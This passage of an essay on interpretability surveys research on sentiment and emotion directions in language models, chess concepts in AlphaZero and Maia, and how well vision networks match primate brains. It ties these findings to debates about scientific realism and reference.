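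To test whether Pythia-2.8B uses the direction, they removed it from every token at every layer. They tested only film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. It fell to 62 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one per cent.

Removing the direction only at commas still reduced accuracy to 82 per cent. A comma is neither positive nor negative, so the model must have been storing a summary of the preceding words there. Tigges and colleagues studied this further with short stories. In one, John loves parties, Mark hates them, and the model has to predict how John feels about an invitation. Swapping the information stored at the commas affected the prediction about as much as swapping the information at the words before them. As they added irrelevant sentences between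 the preference and the question, the punctuation came to matter more, and eventually slightly more than the original phrase.

The change of architecture helps explain this. A recurrent network has to carry sentiment forward in its running state, where later words can overwrite it. A transformer can read from any earlier position, so it can store a summary at a comma and retrieve it later.

### Whether one direction is enough

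Tigges and colleagues doubted that they had found a single universal feature. They suspected that their direction was the main component of several related directions and could be split further.

Even the number of features depends partly on how we describe them. The researchers also found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If this direction is $x$ and the sentiment direction is $y$, then $x+y$ is a direction for positive words and $x-y$ is a direction for negative ones. We can describe the same two dimensions as charge and sentiment or as separate positive and negative features, so a study that finds two features where an earlier one found one has not necessarily found a change in the model.

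More recent studies often start from emotions. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, gave language models short stories about eight emotions and a neutral state. They averaged the activations for each and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. This direction tracked valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The valence axes had a correlation of 0.995 across six sizes of Qwen3, but only 0.585 between model families.

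They could not detect the axis in three older small models, including a Pythia model. But Tigges and colleagues had found a working sentiment direction in Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The failure may therefore be due to the method or the size of the models, rather than to the axis existing only in newer models.

The effect of removing the direction seems to depend on how it is tested. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) removed a similar axis at every layer while three models classified film-review sentences, and accuracy fell by between 5.5 and 37.2 percentage points. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point. But when the paper removed the axis from the activations of Qwen3-4B and trained a new classifier on what was left, the classifier did almost as well as before.

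| Study | Model | New classifier trained after removal? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donnelly and Roegiest | 2017 recurrent network | Yes | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Radwan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Yes | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | No | 100% | 62% |
| Radwan | Llama 3 8B | No | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| Radwan | Qwen3-1.7B | No | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| Radwan | Qwen3-8B | No | 87.6% | 50.5% |

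(The Qwen3-4B figures are the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive sentence above a random negative one. The others are accuracies.)

The results are consistent because the two kinds of experiment test different things. A new classifier can use sentiment information from anywhere in the activations, and much of it lies outside the main direction. The model's own later layers are not retrained, so they perform worse when the information is missing from the direction they learned to use. Many parts of the activations encode sentiment in both the old network and the transformers, but the transformers rely heavily on one direction to classify it.

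It is uncertain how heavily models rely on such directions. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, extracted directions for eight emotions from two Qwen2.5 models. Using only a tweet's positions along these directions, a classifier labelled about 89 per cent of tweets correctly for the smaller model and 91 per cent for the larger. But removing all eight directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random changes of matched size did. These results may differ from Radwan's partly because Khan and colleagues intervened at a single layer, so later layers could have recovered sentiment from what remained.

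A single direction misses much of the difference between positive and negative text, even when it separates the two well. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, in four tones and for four audiences. They subtracted the activations for each negative text from those for its positive partner. The average difference pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the tone or audience. But removing that direction from the individual differences left between 83 and 91 per cent of their length.

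The remaining 83 per cent of the length overstates the remainder's share, because lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. The direction accounted for about 31 per cent of the squared length ($1-0.83^2\approx0.31$), which leaves about 69 per cent. Some of the remainder reflected tone and audience. When Du and colleagues used this part to change the tone of Llama's writing, 98.7 per cent of the outputs kept the requested sentiment. It therefore seems to affect how a model expresses a judgement more than which judgement it expresses.

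Emotions need more dimensions too. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, ran 36,308 Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels through seven models. When they grouped the activations without the labels, the activations divided most clearly into two groups that largely matched positive and negative emotions. But the average activations for the 28 labels varied along roughly 8 to 12 dimensions, and linear probes could recover many of the finer distinctions.

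Anthropic found a similar structure in a much more capable model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived directions for 171 emotion words from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main axis among these directions accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. Another axis tracked arousal, the intensity of an emotion. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement of emotions also matched human ratings of pleasantness and intensity in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B.

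These directions affect what Claude does. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model considered an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and strengthening the "hostile" direction made it less likely to. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. Punctuation matters here too, since the emotion directions at the colon just before Claude's reply predicted the reply's emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (0.59).

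It is less clear whether scale produces the finer detail. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the emotion in 5,000 situations and built a tree from the probabilities of 135 emotion words. If a model tends to give "joy" a high probability whenever "optimism" is likely, but not the reverse, optimism becomes a branch of joy. GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree, while the trees of Llama models grew more complex from 8 billion to 70 billion to 405 billion parameters. But these trees are built from outputs, and a small model could encode distinctions that its outputs don't show. Iyer and colleagues studied the activations of models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size in how well the groups matched the 28 labels.

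Larger models seem to depend less on obvious words. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), removing emotion keywords lowered performance at sorting texts into eight emotions by 4.6 to 6.6 per cent in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but by 1.3 to 1.9 per cent in one with 8 billion. Later models therefore have a richer set of emotion features as well as the positive-negative distinction, which remains the largest single difference among those features.

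### Whether the old and new features refer to the same thing

Sentiment was relocated, from one prominent unit to a direction and from a running state to punctuation marks, and probably restructured somewhat, but it was not clearly abandoned. A pessimist could still object that researchers have given the same name to different things. Philosophers of science met the same difficulty with theoretical terms, since a word can stay in use while everything scientists believe about its object changes.

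The causal theory of reference is one answer. Saul Kripke proposed it for names, and Putnam extended it to scientific terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a term such as "electricity" gets its reference when someone introduces it to name whatever causes certain observable effects. On this view, later scientists can reject everything that person believed about electricity and still be talking about the same thing, so a change of theory need not mean that the old term referred to nothing.

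On this theory, the phrase "the sentiment neuron" could introduce a feature that represents whatever property of the text made that unit's value rise and fall. Radford and colleagues were wrong to think that the unit held nearly all the network's information about sentiment, but it could still have tracked the same property as a direction in Pythia or Qwen. That property would be the attitude a writer expresses, not the quality of the film or product.

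The main objection is that this makes successful reference too easy. If "phlogiston" refers to whatever causes burning, then it refers to oxygen, and the chemists who believed in phlogiston were right that it existed. Almost any term introduced to explain a real effect would refer to something, and Laudan's counterexamples would no longer count as counterexamples, even though no one had shown that the old theories were close to the truth.

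The problem is worse for features, because something in the input always makes a feature active. A tissue classifier that responds to one hospital's stain does refer to the stain. If that counts as successful reference, no feature can fail to refer, and we learn nothing from finding that reference persists.

A stricter version requires the cause to also fit the core of the original description. Oxygen fails this test because burning substances take it up, whereas they were supposed to give off phlogiston. For the sentiment neuron, the cause has to be something like approval or disapproval, and the evidence for this is good but incomplete. The unit worked on film reviews although the network had trained only on product reviews, which is evidence against its relying on a cue specific to shopping. But the experiment with "Wonderful" shows that the network's final state could reflect the last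 word rather than the meaning of the whole sentence.

Valence and sentiment are also probably not quite the same property. A reviewer who calls a film heartbreaking may be praising it. The valence axis that Radwan and colleagues derived from emotional stories ranked a random positive film-review sentence above a random negative one 83 per cent of the time, while a classifier trained on all the activations did so 91 per cent of the time. Praise for sad films and complaints about cheerful ones would therefore test continuity better than ordinary reviews. If the 2017 neuron tracked the reviewer's verdict on such sentences and a modern valence axis tracked the film's mood, they would be different features that usually give the same result.

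## Chess concepts in AlphaZero as it surpassed human play

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have a feature for praise only because human writers praise things. By contrast, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games and became stronger than the best human players. Any human concept it has must therefore have come from the game itself, and researchers can check whether the concept survived as AlphaZero improved.

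### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and usually arrives at better move probabilities than the network's own. Training then repeats three steps:

1. AlphaZero plays games against itself, using the network and the search.
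2. The network learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the results of the games.
3. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network takes over the self-play.

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights and gives all opening moves roughly equal probability. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained it for 1 million steps and compared checkpoints from different stages of training. Co-author Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, analysed games that checkpoints played against each other.

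### Which human concepts the network learned

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluated positions with a formula its programmers wrote. The formula has terms for features such as material (the total value of each side's pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. An earlier, longer version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), lists 93 concepts from Stockfish and 116 that the researchers programmed themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

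McGrath and colleagues calculated these concepts for positions from human games, then trained linear probes to predict them from AlphaZero's activations. They fitted each probe by minimising its prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$, which pushes most of the probe's weights $w$ to zero. They trained a separate probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint, and plotted the scores to show when and where each concept became readable. For numerical concepts, the score is $r^2$, the share of the variation that the probe predicts.

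In many of these plots the scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps. After that they rose quickly over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. Probes usually did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, so training had made the concepts readable. Individual concepts followed different paths:

| Concept | What happened to the probe's score |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Above 0.75 from 64,000 steps, then level |
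| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Kept rising through the layers |
| Stockfish's threats score | Rose, then fell late in training |
| Stockfish's material score | Fell in the later layers after about 100,000 steps |
| Stockfish's imbalance score, which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces | Readable in early layers but not in the last |

Of these concepts, the total score is the closest to a complete human theory of chess. It did not become harder to predict as AlphaZero improved, as it should have if superhuman play had required a completely different theory. The probe was most accurate after a million steps, at layer 10.

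Much of the network is still unexplained, however. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into components without using human labels, they could not interpret most of those in the later layers.

### How AlphaZero values the pieces

Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. To see whether AlphaZero's evaluations fit these values, McGrath and colleagues approximated the network's value output with

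$$\hat v=\tanh(w^{\top}d+b)$$

where $d$ lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one player has than the other, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Dividing each weight in $w$ by the pawn's weight gives the value of a piece in pawns. In three training runs from different random weights, the values approached the conventional ones after 128,000 steps.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimated the piece values from the results of AlphaZero's games instead, and got 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. The values were quite different in versions of chess with more mobile pawns, so they depend on the rules. Human players seem to have discovered roughly the right values for ordinary chess.

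McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value output from Stockfish's main terms. Material and space mattered first, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000. Kramnik saw a similar order in the games. The version at 16,000 steps lost because it evaluated material poorly, whereas the later versions differed mainly in how well they handled king safety and attack.

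### Two explanations for a falling probe score

When a probe's score falls, AlphaZero may have stopped representing the concept, or it may have absorbed the concept into a better one that a linear probe can't detect. The longer version of the paper raises both possibilities.

AlphaZero is unlikely to have abandoned the concept of material. After about 100,000 training steps, the material score became harder to recover from the later layers with a probe, but the piece values were settling near their conventional levels at around the same time, so the network's evaluations still depended on material. The later layers may have combined material with other considerations, or stopped representing it separately once earlier layers had used it.

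Threats are harder to settle, but a better player would have good reason to disagree with Stockfish's formula. Stockfish's search follows exchanges of pieces to their end, so its formula doesn't need to account for them. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little. McGrath and colleagues found signs of this in the probe's largest errors on the total score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

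A better concept can therefore lower the score even if a probe can read it perfectly. Suppose AlphaZero's assessment of threats has a correlation of 0.8 with Stockfish's. A probe that recovered AlphaZero's assessment exactly, and used no other information, would get an $r^2$ of only $0.8^2=0.64$. This explanation fits Kramnik's opinion that the version at 128,000 steps understood much better than its predecessor which attacks would succeed.

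A more direct test would be whether the program still acts on a concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, using an AlphaZero program that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They built positions that the program could win only by using a particular pattern. One such pattern was the bridge, a pair of pieces with two possible links, so that if the opponent blocks one, the player can complete the other. By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns they tested. Similar positions in chess could show whether AlphaZero responds to threats that the probe no longer finds.

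Imbalance is the best candidate for a concept that AlphaZero abandoned. Its weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluations rose slightly at 32,000 steps, then quickly fell back to almost zero. But it never contributed much, so AlphaZero's earlier success did not depend on it the way the caloric theory's success supposedly depended on caloric.

### Concepts that human games lack

AlphaZero could have kept most human concepts and still gained its extra strength from concepts that people don't have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

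They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. (A lead of 75 points means an expected score of about 61 per cent.) For each position they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a concept vector $v$ by solving

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+}\ge v^{\top}z_t^{-}\ \text{for all } t\le T$$

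Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the worse continuation. The solution is a direction, built from as few units as possible, along which the preferred continuation scores at least as high as the worse one at every move. Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.

This produced many candidates, and they used two filters to select among them:

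- **Teachability.** An early checkpoint, which chose the same move as the final AlphaZero less than 20 per cent of the time, trained on examples of the concept. Schut and colleagues then tested it on new examples. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each vector from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games, and then from its activations on human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent of those remaining.

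Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both filters. Because the novelty filter only compares games, a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could still count as new.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

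| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Some of the gain could be due to chance or to easier puzzles, since there were only four players and each round used different puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would help separate this effect from learning a particular concept.

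One puzzle shows how a new concept can depend on old ones. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. This trades nine points for six by the conventional values, yet White is better afterwards. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

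A player must know what a queen is normally worth to recognise this as a sacrifice. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do, which doesn't mean it ignores material. They also found that the new concept was linked to the known concepts of space and recapturing pieces. The evidence suggests that AlphaZero added concepts and combined familiar ones in new ways, but a search for new concepts can't show how many old ones AlphaZero lost.

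Something similar happened in Go. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, found the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, and then found variations nobody knew. Top players now study these variations and use them in competition.

### Winning as a standard of success

The rules of chess determine who wins, whatever concepts the players use, so researchers can show that a later checkpoint is better and not just different. AlphaZero at 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the version at 16,000. The version at 64,000 steps won 79 of 100 games against the one at 32,000, drew 20 and lost one. Ethics has no agreed standard of this kind for showing that a later set of concepts is better than an earlier one.

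The same standard can settle disagreements between AlphaZero and human experts. If grandmasters think a queen sacrifice is unsound, they can play on from that position and see who wins. By contrast, researchers usually test a sentiment model by checking whether it agrees with human labels, so a model that understood sentiment better than the labellers would appear to make mistakes.

Game results have also counted against the human formula. *PAWN* (2026) recounts that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, which later regained first place with the help of a learned evaluation. The newest version, Stockfish 18, is rated 3692. The original Stockfish, at an estimated 2747, would not be expected to win any of 100 games against it. A pessimist could fairly call this the replacement of a successful theory, but it doesn't mean that the formula's concepts were worthless. AlphaZero's evaluation is also learned,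 and the old formula's total score can still largely be read from its activations.

A program can play far better than people and still partly lack a human concept, because winning tests the program as a whole rather than each of its concepts. Lovering and colleagues note that AlphaZero was exceptionally strong at Go but seemed unable to follow all the consequences of a ladder, a basic pattern of repeated threats to capture.

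Equally strong networks can also prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. Of four AlphaZero training runs, two gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and two gave the other a probability of over 85 per cent. Someone who studied only one run could easily mistake its preference for a discovery about chess. The piece values are better supported because they were much the same in different runs.

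### Chess networks at different levels of skill

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that strong play leads away from human concepts. They studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers but typically only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15.

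But this compares layers within one network, not a weaker network with a stronger one. As with material in AlphaZero, the last layers may no longer need to represent these concepts separately. Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so memorised openings don't help. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate there, and the network plays much worse. So in this comparison, human concepts were harder to detect where the network was weaker.

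The Maia networks allow a more direct comparison of skill levels because they predict the moves of human players at a chosen rating, so researchers can change the playing strength without changing the weights. They cover only roughly the human range, because they learned to imitate people. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected positions in which Maia-2 blundered at its lowest setting but found the best move at higher ones. On these positions, it chose the best move 14.4 per cent of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4 per cent at 1800 to 1999. Yet probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96 per cent accurate at every setting.

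The weaker settings therefore encoded the concepts but used them less. When Jiao and colleagues strengthened features related to the relevant concept, accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when they strengthened random features. Retraining only the final layer raised it to 82.8 per cent. McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on AlphaZero's activations, so its use of a concept could also have changed while the probe's score stayed the same.

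Skill can also affect which layers a network relies on. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed the attention heads of Maia-3 one at a time and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed. As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and by about half a layer for forks by other pieces. One early head contributed about the same amount throughout, while deeper heads became more important. This is partly relocation, since the network recognised the same forks at every setting but relied more on later layers to choose them at higher ratings.

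## Image features and the match between vision models and brains

AlphaZero's piece values were much the same across training runs of one program. Image networks allow a broader comparison, because researchers have built hundreds of them with different designs, sizes and training data. Neuroscientists have recorded how the brains of monkeys and people respond to pictures, so researchers can also compare the networks with successful visual systems outside machine learning.

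### Features that many image networks share

The first layer of almost any network trained on photographs contains edge detectors, which are units that respond to a boundary between light and dark at a particular angle. It also contains units that respond to contrasts between colours. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues argued that networks also resemble one another in the next few layers. They found curve detectors, which respond to curved edges facing a particular way, in four networks of different design: AlexNet, VGG19, InceptionV1 and ResNetV2-50. The same four networks had high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of a small patch is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth. Ludwig Schubert and colleagues studied these in 2021 and suggested that they help a network find the outline of an object against a blurred background.

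To work out what a unit responds to, these researchers looked at the photographs that activated it most and used feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image step by step to activate the unit as strongly as possible. They then looked for units in other networks that gave similar pictures. Some of those networks were trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet, the collection of labelled objects that most image networks learn from.

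This method can show that a feature recurs, but not how many features don't. Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal. People also tend to look for features they can recognise, and some units have no obvious description, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A list of shared features made this way is biased towards persistence, as is a history of training based on the finished model's dictionary.

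Later layers seem to have less in common. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2015 stitching experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found that networks' early layers were more interchangeable than their later ones. But some later features do recur. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", units for similar visual concepts in networks that differed in design, task and training data.

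Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner made a more systematic comparison in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025). They split the activations of many networks into dimensions, each a direction along which images differ, and measured how far each one recurred in other networks. They then compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The shared dimensions matched human brain activity better than those found in only one network. Together, fewer than ten of a network's most widely shared dimensions matched the brain about as well as the whole network did.

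*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a similar result for 162 networks, with 50 dimensions from each. The shared dimensions had clear interpretations and predicted which objects people judge to be similar. They also predicted the activity of neurons in macaques' inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a region near the end of the visual pathway that helps to recognise objects.

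This match is better evidence for realism than agreement among networks alone, because monkeys don't learn to see from ImageNet. But if fewer than ten dimensions account for most of the match, it provides little evidence about the many other features a network needs to distinguish, for example, dog breeds.

### More accurate networks and the primate brain

In the early 2010s, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the activity of IT neurons better. If that trend had continued, it would have supported the idea that better models approach a single correct way of representing objects.

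Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that it had reversed. They tested 135 networks against recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 images, shifted to many positions so that the recordings showed which part of the picture each neuron responded to. For every layer of a network, they fitted a linear map from the layer's activations to the neurons' responses and used it to predict the responses to an image left out of the fitting. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation the noisy recordings allowed. Each network received the score of its best layer.

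Among the networks that best matched IT at each level of ImageNet accuracy, the more accurate ones matched it less well. The recordings came from neurons chosen for their response to faces, which could have distorted the result because faces are not an ImageNet category. But Linsley and colleagues found the same trade-off for 104 networks on three other sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity.

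Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that on one Brain-Score dataset the match improved until networks were about 70 per cent accurate on ImageNet and explained roughly half the variance in the neurons' responses, then declined. Neither paper gives a single figure for the decline, but in the 2023 study, a network with 84.9 per cent accuracy predicted IT no better than one with 74.3 per cent. In the 2025 study, EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019.

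Linsley and colleagues think the cause is that accurate networks have learned to use different parts of the image than people do. Players of an online game called ClickMe marked the parts of each picture they found most useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement peaked at about half the variance, in a network of middling accuracy, and dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which often relied on background textures and even watermarks.

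A watermark can help a network identify an object if photographs of that kind of object often come from the same agency. It then plays the same role as the local stain in a tissue classifier that works at only one hospital. This supports the challenge to the inference from success to truth, though in an unexpected way. In Laudan's examples, the discarded theory was the one whose terms referred to nothing. Here the more successful networks seem to rely less on the object than the older ones did, and more on accidents of how people photograph it.

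However, accuracy doesn't seem to require this change. Six networks in the 2023 study were trained with a neural harmonizer, which penalises a network when the pixels it relies on differ from those that people marked. These networks matched IT significantly better than the best of the others, although they explained only 50 to 60 per cent of the variance. Since the harmonizer worked on several existing designs, the change was probably due more to training than to design. The harmonised networks were between 69 and 79 per cent accurate, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well in the most accurate networks.

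The decline may also be partly a plateau. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks themselves, so that they could vary size and data separately. They compared the networks with recordings from IT and three earlier visual areas, and with the mistakes that primates make when recognising objects. They summarised the results with two curves, where $C$ is the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations:

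$$S_{\text{brain}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16},\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

A score of 1 is the best possible. As $C$ grows, the last term in each equation shrinks towards zero, so the brain score can never exceed 0.48, but the behaviour score keeps approaching 1. According to these curves, increasing computation from $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ operations raises the brain score from 0.42 to 0.44 and the behaviour score from 0.39 to 0.47. The mistakes of larger networks therefore become more like those of humans, without the networks becoming much more brain-like inside. A curve of this form can't turn downwards, so it would also show a slight decline as a plateau.

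A third study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025), found that the match kept improving with size. It compared human brain scans with DINOv3, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled images. The average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rose from 0.096 for the network with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for the one with 1.1 billion. These figures are low partly because they average over the whole brain, and the best-predicted spot reached 0.45. The improvement is small for a network about fifty times larger, but it was consistent across the four sizes.

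These results are compatible because Raugel and colleagues varied the size of one design trained without labels, whereas Linsley and colleagues compared many designs that engineers had tuned for accuracy on ImageNet. The match to the brain can improve as one design grows and still get worse as accuracy rises across designs. Together, the three studies are evidence against a general rule that better-performing networks match the brain more closely.

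They are weaker evidence that networks abandoned particular features. All three rely on linear maps, and the Othello experiments showed that a linear probe can miss information that a network encodes in another form. An accurate network might still encode a dog's face in a way that predicts the responses of IT neurons poorly. The comparison with ClickMe is more informative because it measures what affects the network's decisions, but it only shows which pixels matter and doesn't identify the features the network computes from them.

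### Whether more capable models grow more alike

Even if networks stop becoming more like the brain, they might still become more like one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim that this happens even among models trained on different kinds of data. They argue that as vision models and language models get larger, their measures of which things are similar increasingly match, because the models are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

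Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each picture $i$, the researchers listed the $k=10$ other pictures whose activations were closest to it, $N_A(i)$. They did the same for its caption, $N_B(i)$, and measured how far the lists overlapped:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

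If the two models' lists of the ten items nearest to a picture of a lighthouse have three items in common, the lighthouse contributes 0.3. Language models that predicted text better scored higher with vision models, but the scores were low in absolute terms. Koepke and colleagues report 0.135 for one typical pair, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

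Gröger and colleagues applied their correction for width and depth to this test. The correction reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They instead proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which items are close neighbours.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this is the wrong distinction. Shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. To separate these two differences, they used a global measure that ignores exact distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, and counts how many links two models have in common. After the correction for width and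 depth, this overlap also tended to rise with model size. It was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models.

They then added a requirement that distances agree. Each shared link or neighbour counted for

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained. The second column, calculated from the formula, is the weight of a pair whose distance is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other.

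| $\tau$ | Weight of a 10% mismatch | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The test in the last row is very strict, so its low figures are unsurprising. More importantly, the increase with model size also faded as the test became stricter. Larger models agree more about which items belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart the items are.

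Koepke and colleagues raise a more basic problem with using only 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, a photograph of a car may have few other cars to be near, so its nearest neighbours will be the same in both models. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for the vision model and captions that name the same make for the language model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop. The score between vision and language models stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at one per cent of the collection. Ten neighbours were also about one per cent of the original collection, so the original test mainly measured agreement on broad categories. Stronger language models tended to agree more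 with vision models, but this trend levelled off among recent language models.

Pictures and captions contain different information. A caption seldom mentions which way a car is facing, for example, so this disagreement doesn't show that either model is wrong. But the result does limit the hypothesis to something like agreement about what kind of object is shown, such as a car.

This kind of broad agreement extends to how models use their features. Murphy and Brostow found that the directions language models use to make words more likely line up, after a rotation, with the directions image classifiers use for categories. Rotating a word's direction into the text input of an image generator changed the object in the generated picture.

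Even complete convergence among large models would not settle whether features persist, because the models could all have dropped the same features of smaller models. Physicists, for example, agreed with one another about heat once they had given up caloric. To show that features persist, researchers also have to compare large models with small ones.

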